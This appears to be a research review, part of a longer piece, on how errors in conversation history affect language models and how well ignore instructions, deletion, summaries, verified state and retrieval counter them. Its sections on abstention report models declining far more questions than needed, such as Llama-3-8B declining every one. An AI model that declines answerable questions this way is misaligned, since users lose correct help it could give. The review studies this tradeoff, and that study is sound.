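*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier information disrupted memory of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. Because earlier information interferes more, a correction near the end of a conversation has no guaranteed advantage. This may help explain why Shnaidman's user and system resets restored the same number of model-test pairs.

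Repeating an instruction would keep a recent copy of it in the input. The closest test of this is a small pilot by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations with an assistant. In one, the assistant received periodic reminders to stay grounded. In another, it was given a safety-minded role once, and in the third it received neither. Automated judges scored how far the assistant endorsed unsupported beliefs, from −1 to 4.

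Periodic reminders lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). Compared with the single framing, they lowered it by only 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher, so any added benefit was probably small in these conversations. But the two interventions differed in content as well as frequency, so the pilot does not isolate the effect of repetition. It also did not test an instruction to ignore earlier dialogue.

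### When the system prompt starts the errors

A system prompt can also determine whether a model's own earlier replies cause harm. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a real flight over San Francisco Bay, with the pilot's messages fixed in advance. They wrote five system prompts, ranging from a simple description of the role to a long list of rules, prohibitions and examples. In one condition the conversation history contained the model's own replies, while in the other the software replaced each reply with what the real controller had said.

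The table gives the average ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely a reply matches the real controller's words and their order. All the models in this comparison were also given a transcript of another flight.

| System prompt | Model's own history | Real controller's history |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Role and local conditions | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| Added priorities | 0.243 | 0.224 |
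| Strict rules | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Strict rules, more examples and restrictions | 0.159 | 0.224 |

Under the three lighter prompts, the models did at least as well with their own history as with the real one, but under the most restrictive prompt they did much worse with their own. They began to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each such reply made the next one more likely. In one case, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the flight over to the next airport. With the real history, it gave the right airport and radio frequency at the same turn.

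The researchers replaced the history and kept the prompt the same, so the result is evidence that the earlier replies caused the decline. It also shows that extra rules can create the pattern they are supposed to prevent. An operator who adds a strict instruction to ignore earlier dialogue to a crowded system prompt may run a similar risk, although Ghazanfari and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

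Even the accurate history made models hallucinate more. The real controller often gave wind and pressure readings, and models that had read those messages began to invent their own. Their average score for freedom from hallucination fell from 2.9 to 2.4 on a five-point scale.

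## What does ignoring the history cost?

A model that ignores its earlier dialogue may lose facts and requirements from the user, as well as its own correct work. It may also become more cautious, giving fewer false answers but also fewer useful ones. In tests on real conversations, answers became much worse when researchers deleted the whole history, but often stayed about as good when they cut each earlier reply to one sentence. No published experiment appears to compare how often a model declines to answer with and without an ignore instruction, but prompts that invite a model to say "I don't know" can halve its correct answers or eliminate nearly all of them.

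### How much history a model needs

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of real chats with AI assistants. Each conversation had 5 to 10 rounds of one user message and one reply, on subjects such as programming, finance and creative writing. Four models answered every user message after the first: Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Each model answered with the full history and with four reduced versions of it.

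GPT-5 read the whole conversation and compared each answer with the one written from the full history. It picked a winner or declared a tie, separately for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on 74 for quality and 75 for topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each reduced history as with the full one.

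| History | User's earlier messages | Model's earlier replies | Comparable quality | Comparably on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | All | One sentence each | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | The latest | The latest | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replies omitted | All | A placeholder for each | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Everything deleted | None | None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard for "comparable" is generous. A reduced history counts as comparable even if its win rate is significantly lower, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals is at most 10 percentage points.

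Summaries did best and often beat the full history. They also shortened the median answer by about 25%, because models given their full replies tended to repeat them. In one conversation about training neural networks, the model's third answer with the full history mostly answered the second question again. Length limits may have exaggerated the summaries' advantage. Qwen3-4B could write only 1,024 tokens and GPT-OSS-20B only 2,048, so a rambling answer was more likely to run out of tokens before it reached the point.

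One reason so little history was enough is that many messages didn't depend on it. GPT-5 classed 36.4% of the user's later messages as self-contained, such as "Outline an unmade Wes Anderson film". The rest depended on the conversation in some way. Specific feedback on an earlier reply, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, made up 30.5% of later messages, and 33.1% referred back without specific feedback, as in "Reflect on your response".

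### Losing what the user said

In one of the conversations, the user listed the disks available for a storage server, said what some of them were for, and asked for a layout. Later the user wrote that redundancy mattered most and asked for a revised plan. A model that ignored everything before that message would not know which disks to plan for.

Deleting the whole history did much more damage than omitting only the model's replies, so losing the user's messages probably explains a good part of the damage. The comparison is not exact, because the version without replies also had a system prompt with the instruction "Focus only on answering the user's most recent message". This is close to an instruction to ignore the history, and it may have lowered that version's scores.

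A stronger model can't make up for missing facts. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could return to the right answer after an error. Neither Llama-3.1-8B nor the much stronger Grok-4.3 ever did so on arithmetic problems whose source figures had dropped out of the model's memory.

An ignore instruction has an advantage over deletion here because the text stays in the input and the user can refer to it again. In the same study, when the whole conversation was still available, directed corrections worked 79% of the time at first and 50% after eight turns, while the success rate of generic corrections fell from 42% to 4%. A user who wants the model to use an earlier fact again is therefore more likely to succeed by naming it.

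### Losing correct work

The model's own replies matter most when the user refers to something in them. One WildChat user asked for in-text citations and a list of references, then wrote "The second one is not working" and, a turn later, "This reference is also not good". Without the reply that contains the list, the model can't identify which reference the user means, but it needs nothing else from the earlier conversation.

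An earlier reply can also cause a bug in a later one. Another user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for drawing many-column data as a flat map. The code used a setting called "jaccard" to measure distances between data points, which suited the task. The user later asked for t-SNE, a similar method, instead. With the full history, GPT-5.2 copied the setting into the new code, where, according to Huang and colleagues, it does not work. With its earlier replies omitted, GPT-5.2 left the setting out. The judge gave the first answer 3 out of 10 and the second 8.

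Huang and colleagues had a Claude model check 729 of GPT-5.2's answers for harmful carry-over from earlier replies. It found some in 104 answers (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind (39 cases), GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed the request. It also wrongly reused code in 30 cases and repeated false facts in 27.

When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 of these cases disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies, not the length of the input, caused the problem. But the result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in its input. The test does not show that the new answers were better overall.

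The value of earlier replies also depends on which model wrote them. In the main experiment, the replies came from the original chats, many of them with GPT-4, so the smaller models were given replies that were probably better than their own. When each model wrote its own history, omitting the replies did less harm. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B gave better answers without their earlier replies, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with them.

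In the video study, Suresh and colleagues found that deleting earlier replies raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points in all six models they tested. Those replies were early guesses, so deleting them lost no useful work. Ignoring earlier replies can lower accuracy when they are right. Accurate earlier answers helped Qwen2.5-7B on finance questions, and GPT-OSS-20B made poorer use of correct drafts after it was trained to resist wrong ones.

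It is hard to predict which turns will benefit from the history. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the turns on which GPT-5.2 would do better with its earlier replies. The classifier used the user's message, the conversation so far and the lengths of both, and reached an F1 of only 0.61. An instruction in the system prompt to ignore earlier dialogue applies to every turn, including those that need the history.

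All these experiments removed text, so they indicate what would be lost if the model obeyed an ignore instruction perfectly. They do not measure the loss from a real instruction. A model that only partly obeys will keep some of the useful material and some of the errors. It could even do worse than if the history were deleted, by disregarding the user's requirements while still repeating a false date.

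### A worked example of caution

Suppose a model answers 100 questions after a dialogue that contains errors, then answers them again with an added instruction to ignore that dialogue. The numbers below are invented.

| Result | Flawed history | Flawed history plus instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 55 |
| False answers | 30 | 15 |
| Non-answers, such as "I don't know" | 10 | 30 |
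| Truthful (correct answers and non-answers) | 70 | 85 |
| Informative (correct and false answers) | 90 | 70 |
| Truthful and informative | 60 | 55 |

TruthfulQA counts an answer as informative if it offers potentially relevant information, "even if the information is false", according to the instructions for human raters reproduced in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022).

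The instruction halves the number of false answers and raises truthfulness by 15 points, but the user gets five fewer correct answers. The model has become more selective rather than better at the questions. Of the answers it gives, 79% are correct (55 of 70), up from 67% (60 of 90).

Whether the instruction is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. If each correct answer counts as 1, each non-answer as 0 and each false answer as −h, the total is 60 − 30h without the instruction and 55 − 15h with it, so the instruction helps if h is greater than 1/3. A false answer surely does more than a third as much harm as a correct one does good when the question is about drug doses, but it may not when someone wants ideas about where to eat.

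A recovery fraction based on truthfulness alone can miss a loss of informative answers. Suppose the same model, without the flawed history, gives 75 correct answers, 15 false ones and 10 non-answers. Its truthfulness is 85%, counting non-answers as truthful, so the instruction has recovered 100% of the lost truthfulness. But the instruction also reduced the number of answers that are both truthful and informative from 60 to 55, so the recovery fraction for those answers is (55 − 60) ÷ (75 − 60), or −33%.

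### Prompts that permit "I don't know"

Experiments on single questions show how strongly a prompt can shift this balance. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. One prompt only asked for an answer, while a second told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

A third prompt, I-CALM, asked the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. It also included a scoring rule of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's chance of being right, p, is above 70%, because p − (1 − p) must exceed 0.4.

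The table converts the published rates into results per 100 questions. Because of rounding, some rows add up to 101.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | False | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 48 | 23 | 30 |
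| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

Allowing GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" removed most of its false answers, but also 53% of the answers it could have given correctly. Zong and colleagues measured this loss by making the model give its best guess after each non-answer. Llama-3-8B was almost perfectly truthful but useless because it declined to answer nearly every question.

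I-CALM was less wasteful for GPT-5 mini and Llama-3-8B, and made little difference for Gemini. Without the request for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%. Even with the full prompt, 36% of its answers were false, so it was not applying the 70% threshold accurately.

Permission can also have too little effect. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical questions with the correct answer missing and the option to choose "insufficient information". GPT-4o chose that option more often than the other models did, but in only 38.2% of cases.

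Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference answer on 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. GPT-5 mini declined half. An instruction that makes a model slightly more hesitant may therefore affect some models much more than others.

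### Does an ignore instruction have this effect?

None of these prompts dealt with a flawed history, and an instruction to ignore the history doesn't have to mention uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from KnowMT-Bench, where Chen and colleagues tested their soft instruction on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Measure | Question alone | After a conversation | After a conversation, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
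| Factual F1 | 22.91% | 22.05% | 21.89% |
| Hallucination F1 | 2.77% | 3.12% | 3.05% |
| Tokens per correct fact | 365 | 434 | 417 |

The instruction reversed about 20% of the small rise in hallucination and recovered 25% of the lost efficiency, but factual F1 fell slightly further. Chen and colleagues do not report how many answers were non-answers, though the scores suggest that the instruction added few. Factual F1 fell by 0.16 points, but it would have fallen by about 2.2 if the instruction had turned a random 10% of the answers into non-answers, which score zero, and left the rest unchanged. The number of tokens per correct fact also fell, whereas extra non-answers would have raised it, because the formula assigns the worst value in the set to any answer without a correct fact.

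This is reassuring only for a soft instruction, because other prompts can make a model too cautious. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, reduced hallucination but lowered factual F1 to 19.84%.

Under the stricter instruction that Dutta and colleagues used, 29% of the answers were refusals or hedges. But the team did not ask the same questions in the same conversations without the instruction, so the conflict in the history may have caused the hesitancy.

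A better test would vary the ignore instruction and the permission to decline separately. The prompts in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) could be a starting point. They all tell the model to answer from its own knowledge, but only some also tell it to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Running both kinds after a flawed history, with and without an instruction to ignore that history, would show whether the instruction alone makes a model hesitant or does so only when the prompt also allows it to decline.

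## Does changing the history work better than the instruction?

Changing the history usually works better, because text that never reaches the model can't mislead it. In the most direct comparison, a small model still revealed a fact in 54 of 96 conversations after an instruction to forget it, and in 13 after the software removed the exchange that contained it. The advantage shrinks, and deletion can do worse than the instruction, when the deleted text contained something the task needs. More selective remedies are meant to avoid that problem, but they require knowing more about the error.

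| Remedy | What the model reads | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or blank out the model's replies | The user's messages | Nothing | The model's correct work |
| Replace the history with a verified state | A record of the current facts and the newest message | A program that tracks those facts | Suits only tasks with a well-defined state |
| Rebuild the request | A fresh statement of what the user wants | A second model that reads the user's messages separately | Two or three extra model calls per turn |
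| Repair the faulty turn | The history without the misreading | A rejected answer and a list of possible goals | Questions to the user |
| Add evidence | The whole history plus retrieved documents | A reliable document collection | A longer input that still contains the errors |

Most studies of these remedies compare the changed history with the original and do not test an instruction to ignore earlier dialogue, but two come close to comparing a changed history directly with such an instruction.

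### An instruction to forget compared with deletion

In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on conversations containing one exchange that the user wanted forgotten. One deletion method, a rebuild, reran the model on the conversation without that exchange. Another edited the model's memory to exclude the computations stored for that exchange.

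In one conversation, the user mentioned a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. When Ramesh instructed the model to forget the update, it still answered $400,000. When Ramesh deleted the update, either by memory editing or by a rebuild, it answered $350,000. Over all 96 conversations, the model revealed the deleted answer in 54 after the instruction, 15 after memory editing and 13 after a rebuild. The answers it still revealed after a rebuild could have come from the remaining text or the model's training.

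Deletion did little harm to the rest of the conversation. The model gave the expected answer to an unrelated question in 46 conversations when nothing was deleted, 46 after a rebuild and 44 after editing. In a separate timing test, editing took about 36 times as long as rerunning the ordinary model on the shortened conversation.

The 96 conversations are three variants each of 32 cases, so they provide fewer than 96 independent tests. They also concern personal facts, which the model can get only from the conversation. A model told to ignore a false date for the Eiffel Tower may know the right one from training, so an instruction could work better for facts of that kind.

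*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) also compares an instruction with removal, but applies them to a second model, the analyser, instead of the assistant. The analyser reads a conversation and writes out what the user wants, and the assistant uses that statement to answer. In one version, the analyser saw the whole conversation, but its prompt told it to rely only on what the user had stated and to treat the assistant's interpretations as hypotheses. In the other, the software removed the assistant's replies before the analyser read the conversation.

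| Task | Analyser told to rely on the user's statements | Replies removed from the analyser's input |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 40% | 80% |
| Code | 13% | 40% |
| Database queries | 31% | 54% |

Each figure comes from only about 7 to 13 tasks, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. The result matters because the analyser had not written the errors and had a specific procedure for setting them aside. In a separate maths test, final accuracy was 60% with no analyser, 80% with one that saw only the user's messages, and 40% with one that also saw the model's replies.

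### Removing or blanking out the model's replies

The crudest of these remedies removes all the model's replies and keeps the user's messages. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested it on 48 maths problems from Laban and Hayashi's collection, each split across four to nine messages.

| Model | Solved with its replies in the history | Solved without them |
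|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 (0.688) | 43 of 48 (0.896) |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 (0.854) | 46 of 48 (0.958) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 (0.063) | 17 of 48 (0.354) |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be chance. Across the three models, there were 34 cases that a model solved only without its earlier replies in the history and 5 that it solved only with them. Every reply had to end with a final answer or a request for more information. Mistral-7B often kept requesting information after the last message had supplied it, apparently continuing the pattern of its earlier replies.

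A much larger experiment found a far smaller benefit. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied questions about images) replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, six kinds of task and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577. Receiving the task in pieces had lowered scores by about 0.186 on average, so replacing the replies recovered roughly 15% of the loss.

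Part of the reason is that large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls but fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained usable code. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 on average, while the other four models gained. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, blanking out the replies turned about half of the failures into successes (303 of 595) but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Because successes were more than twice as common as failures, the net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations.

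The mixture of tasks does not explain the whole difference from Şenol's result, because Li and colleagues used maths problems from the same collection and the average gain on those was at most 0.036. Şenol's models were different and mostly weaker, and the required ending may have given them an unusually strong pattern to repeat. He also removed the replies, whereas Li and colleagues replaced them with a neutral word.

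In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with these long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, so it did not come from shortening the input.

### How often one reply is to blame

Li and colleagues then replaced one model reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. After each replacement, the model regenerated its later replies to the same user messages. They applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one replacement raised the final score.

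This figure looks much more impressive than a gain of 0.027 because it measures something easier to achieve. The sample contains only poor results, so scores had little room to fall. Each conversation also had about six replies to replace and counted as a success if any one replacement helped. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

Regenerating the later replies can also change the result by chance. Li and colleagues regenerated these replies both with and without the replacement for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. The replacement added 0.085 on average, compared with 0.148 in the main test, which had no such control. When they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

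Turn Surgery shows that a single reply can decide the outcome, but it finds that reply by trying each one and checking the answer key, which a live system can't do. A reply's position in the conversation is little help in finding it, since replies near the end were no more likely to be harmful than earlier ones.

Removing all of the assistant's earlier replies fails when they hold information that exists nowhere else. *Agentic Context Management* tests an AI agent that handles telephone support calls by running diagnostic tools, whose results appear only on the assistant's side of the record. With the full history, three models succeeded on 68% to 79% of calls. Without the assistant's messages, they succeeded on none because they kept repeating checks they had already run.

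### Replacing the history with a verified state

Another approach is to discard the transcript and give the model a correct record of the current state. Şenol tested this in 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouses, laboratory containers and project schedules. At each turn, the user reports one or more events and asks a question. For example, the user might report that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part and ask how many it now holds.

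With the full history, the model has to work this out from every delivery and transfer so far, and the history also includes its own earlier answers. If the verified state replaces that history, the model reads only the current ledger and the newest message.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified state, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
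| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy collapsed even in conversations that stayed easy throughout, so harder questions did not cause the collapse. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the verified state.

These gains are an upper bound because the ledger comes from the same program that calculates the right answers, so it never contains a mistake. A summary written by a language model could include the errors it is supposed to remove. The ledger also shortens the input, removes the model's replies and does most of the record-keeping the model would otherwise have to do. Şenol did not test a version with all the user's messages and none of the replies, so the share of the gain that comes from removing errors is unknown. The models tested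 are also much weaker than the strongest available.

The method is still practical when ordinary software can maintain the state, as it can for stock levels or a schedule. By turn 100, it had cut the input from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. Ordinary software can't maintain the state of a factual conversation about history or medicine, so someone would have to verify each statement.

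Waiting for signs of trouble before making the switch is risky. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated replies to the same question became slightly more alike in wording, with average similarity rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement among their answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. A system that monitored for inconsistent answers would therefore have reacted late, if at all.

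### Rebuilding the request

When no program can supply a verified state, a second model can reconstruct what the user wants. In *Agentic Context Management*, this second model, the analyser, first writes a specification from the user's messages alone. It then compares the assistant's work with that specification and lists what is right and wrong. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the specification, the work judged correct and the latest user message.

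The most informative test used all 107 database tasks in Laban and Hayashi's collection, with GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, because testing only the tasks that had failed earlier would have exaggerated the gain. The last column shows the recovery fraction, using a clean baseline in which the assistant received the whole task in one message.

| Input | Accuracy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 56.1% | – |
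| Faithful summary of the history | 53.3% | −7% |
| Model's replies removed | 69.2% | 34% |
| Request rebuilt | 75.7% | 51% |
| Whole task in one message | 94.4% | 100% |

The summary failed because its prompt asked a model to preserve the content, including the mistakes. In 340 such summaries, the model never pointed out an error by the assistant. Summaries worked better in the real chats studied by Huang and colleagues, where repetition was a larger part of the problem.

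Rebuilding also raised accuracy on 100 programming tasks from 83% to 92%. The maths results are less convincing, because in 47% of cases the analyser's output already contained the answer, and there was no gain in the rest.

Another version keeps the old conversation and appends the analyser's notes. On a set of difficult tasks, this raised accuracy from 16% to 53% on code and from 4% to 32% on database queries. Deleting the conversation and keeping the same notes raised accuracy further, to 58% and 48%. So most of the benefit came from the notes' clear restatement of the request, and removing the errors added to it. Each result comes from a single run on about 20 tasks. Also, an instruction to ignore earlier dialogue does not restate the request.

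The method is less selective than it appears. The researchers measured how removing each of 66 passages from the assistant's replies changed accuracy. The rebuilt input kept only five of these passages, and none of the ones that had improved accuracy. In effect, the method removes the replies and restates the user's side, so it is safest when the user's messages contain the whole task. In the support calls, it avoided the total failure caused by removing replies, but success rates were 7 to 12 points lower than with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance.

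In open-ended conversation, whether rebuilding the history works better than just removing the replies depends on which model judges the answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, answers from a rebuilt history won 72% to 89% of comparisons on real chats. When the researchers had three other models rejudge 51 turns, those models preferred the answers from the history without replies.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

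Loci is a method meant to keep the valid part of a conversation and repair only the misreading. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, treat each exchange as adding a note about what the user wants. If a traveller says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes "before 6 p.m.", that note excludes the right flight. When the assistant eventually suggests a wrong flight and the user rejects it, the assistant can infer that some note is probably wrong, but not which one.

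Loci considers every remaining option and works out which notes would have to be wrong if the user wanted it. Each note then receives a score:

cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here b(x) is the estimated probability that the user wants option x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if x fits note i and 0 if it doesn't. The score is therefore the total probability of the options that note i excludes.

Suppose the assistant has noted that the flight should leave before 6 p.m., cost under $300 and be direct. The user has rejected the only flight that fits all three notes. Of the four flights left, two break only the note about time, one breaks only the note about stops, and one breaks the notes about time and price. If each note is 90% reliable, a simple version of the calculation multiplies a flight's weight by 0.9 for each note it fits and by 0.1 for each it breaks. The flights that break one note get 0.081 each, and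 the one that breaks two gets 0.009. A note's score is the combined weight of the flights that break it, divided by the total weight of 0.252. The time note scores 68%, the stops note 32% and the price note 4%. The scores can add up to more than 100% because more than one note may be wrong.

If the highest score is very high, Loci deletes the note without asking the user. If it is moderate, Loci checks the note with the user first. If it is low, the conversation continues unchanged. The next table shows the average number of extra steps before the right answer, counting questions, checks and further wrong guesses.

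| Task | Start again | Check the notes, latest first | Loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game with free-form questions | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Guessing one of 200 bird species | 428.4 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
| Finding travel and booking requirements | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

In the free-form game, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer steps than the best alternative, depending on the subject. Starting again took many steps there because the assistant lost everything it had learned and could misread the answers again. In the booking task, the user could repeat the requirements in a few turns, so starting again took only slightly longer than a careful repair.

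Llama 3.1 8B was not good at finding its own mistakes. When Morosini and colleagues asked it to rank its notes by how likely they were to need repair, recovery took longer. Ranking by Loci cut the number of steps by 41% on average. This suggests that a model may struggle to follow an instruction to ignore only its errors.

Loci needs a rejected answer, a finite list of things the user might want, and a goal that stays the same throughout. Factual conversations rarely meet these conditions. For example, a user who asks about the Eiffel Tower because they don't know the facts may never reject the wrong date.

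### Adding evidence

Retrieval searches a document collection and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The earlier errors stay in place, but the added passages can outweigh them. Chen and colleagues tested this on KnowMT-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Search | Setting | Factual F1 | Hallucination F1 | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Question alone | 19.86% | 3.52% | 367 |
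| None | Conversation | 17.68% | 3.82% | 544 |
| Final question only | Question alone | 40.77% | 1.87% | 194 |
| Final question only | Conversation | 40.19% | 2.27% | 305 |
| Every turn, using that turn's question | Conversation | 41.01% | 2.01% | 231 |
| Every turn, using the whole history | Conversation | 37.82% | 2.35% | 265 |

Searching at every turn raised factual F1 in conversation from 17.68% to 41.01%. The recovery fraction would be over 1,000%, because most of the gain came from retrieving facts that this small model did not know, rather than from recovering the 2.18 points lost in conversation. A fairer measure is the gap in F1 between asking a question alone and asking it in conversation, which shrank from 2.18 points without retrieval to 0.58 with a single search.

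Searching at every turn probably works best because it also makes the earlier answers more accurate, so fewer errors enter the history. Using the whole history as the search query worked worst, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise from earlier turns. A flawed history can therefore affect which evidence the model receives.

Retrieval does not remove the loss when the question is spread over the conversation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, took 750 questions that require several linked facts and had a simulated user reveal them clue by clue. When the search used all the user's messages so far, answer quality across seven retrieval methods and ten models was on average 11.7% lower than when the user asked the whole question at once. The loss was 16.3% when the search used only the latest message, and 17% without any retrieval.

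Part of the loss occurs in the search. A keyword search method did 11.7 points worse when a question was reworded as a list of clues, still in one message. Three methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords did only 1.4 to 2.8 points worse. But even when the search found every supporting passage in both settings, scores were 11.6 points lower in conversation because the models failed to put the evidence together.

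Restating the user's earlier messages fully closed the gap for some of the methods that pick out names or keywords, but only partly closed it for the others. In KnowMT-Bench, by contrast, the final question makes sense on its own, which is probably why retrieval removed so much of the loss there.

### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting a false statement leaves in place any later statements the model based on it. If the model says at turn 2 that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, it may add at turn 5 that the tower was a year old at the World's Fair of 1900. Removing turn 2 leaves the second mistake in the history, and a reader can work out the false date from it.

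*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes the same problem with personal information. In one example, a user tells a model that they live in Paris. Deleting that message and the model's acknowledgement is not enough, because later replies still reveal the location. Limiting the input to the last five messages does not solve the problem either, because those messages can include a reply that reveals the location after the original message has dropped out.

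Ohrimenko therefore proposes a stricter rule. A reply depends on a message if its input included that message or another reply that depended on it. Deleting a message then requires deleting every reply that depends on it. In an ordinary chat, where the software sends the whole transcript each time, every later reply must be deleted. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces these deletions by sending only the relevant messages for each reply and recording which messages each reply used.

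Even Ramesh's rebuild, which runs the model again on the remaining text, does not rewrite later replies, so any copy of the deleted fact in them stays.

Consumer products offer cruder controls, and Ohrimenko found gaps in those of three products. ChatGPT lets users delete whole chats but not single messages, and asking it to forget a fact did not stop the fact from reappearing. In Microsoft's Copilot, a fact removed from the list of saved memories remained in the chat and came up again. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to later prompts still contained the information. According to Ohrimenko, OpenAI says that to remove information, users may have to delete the chat in which they shared or mentioned it.

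When a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new chat is therefore more dependable than deleting the faulty message or telling the model to ignore it. But ChatGPT and Copilot can carry saved memories from one chat to the next, so the user has to separately remove any false statement stored there. The user also has to supply the requirements and facts that are still needed. Writing these out afresh is safer than asking the old chat for a summary, which may repeat the error.
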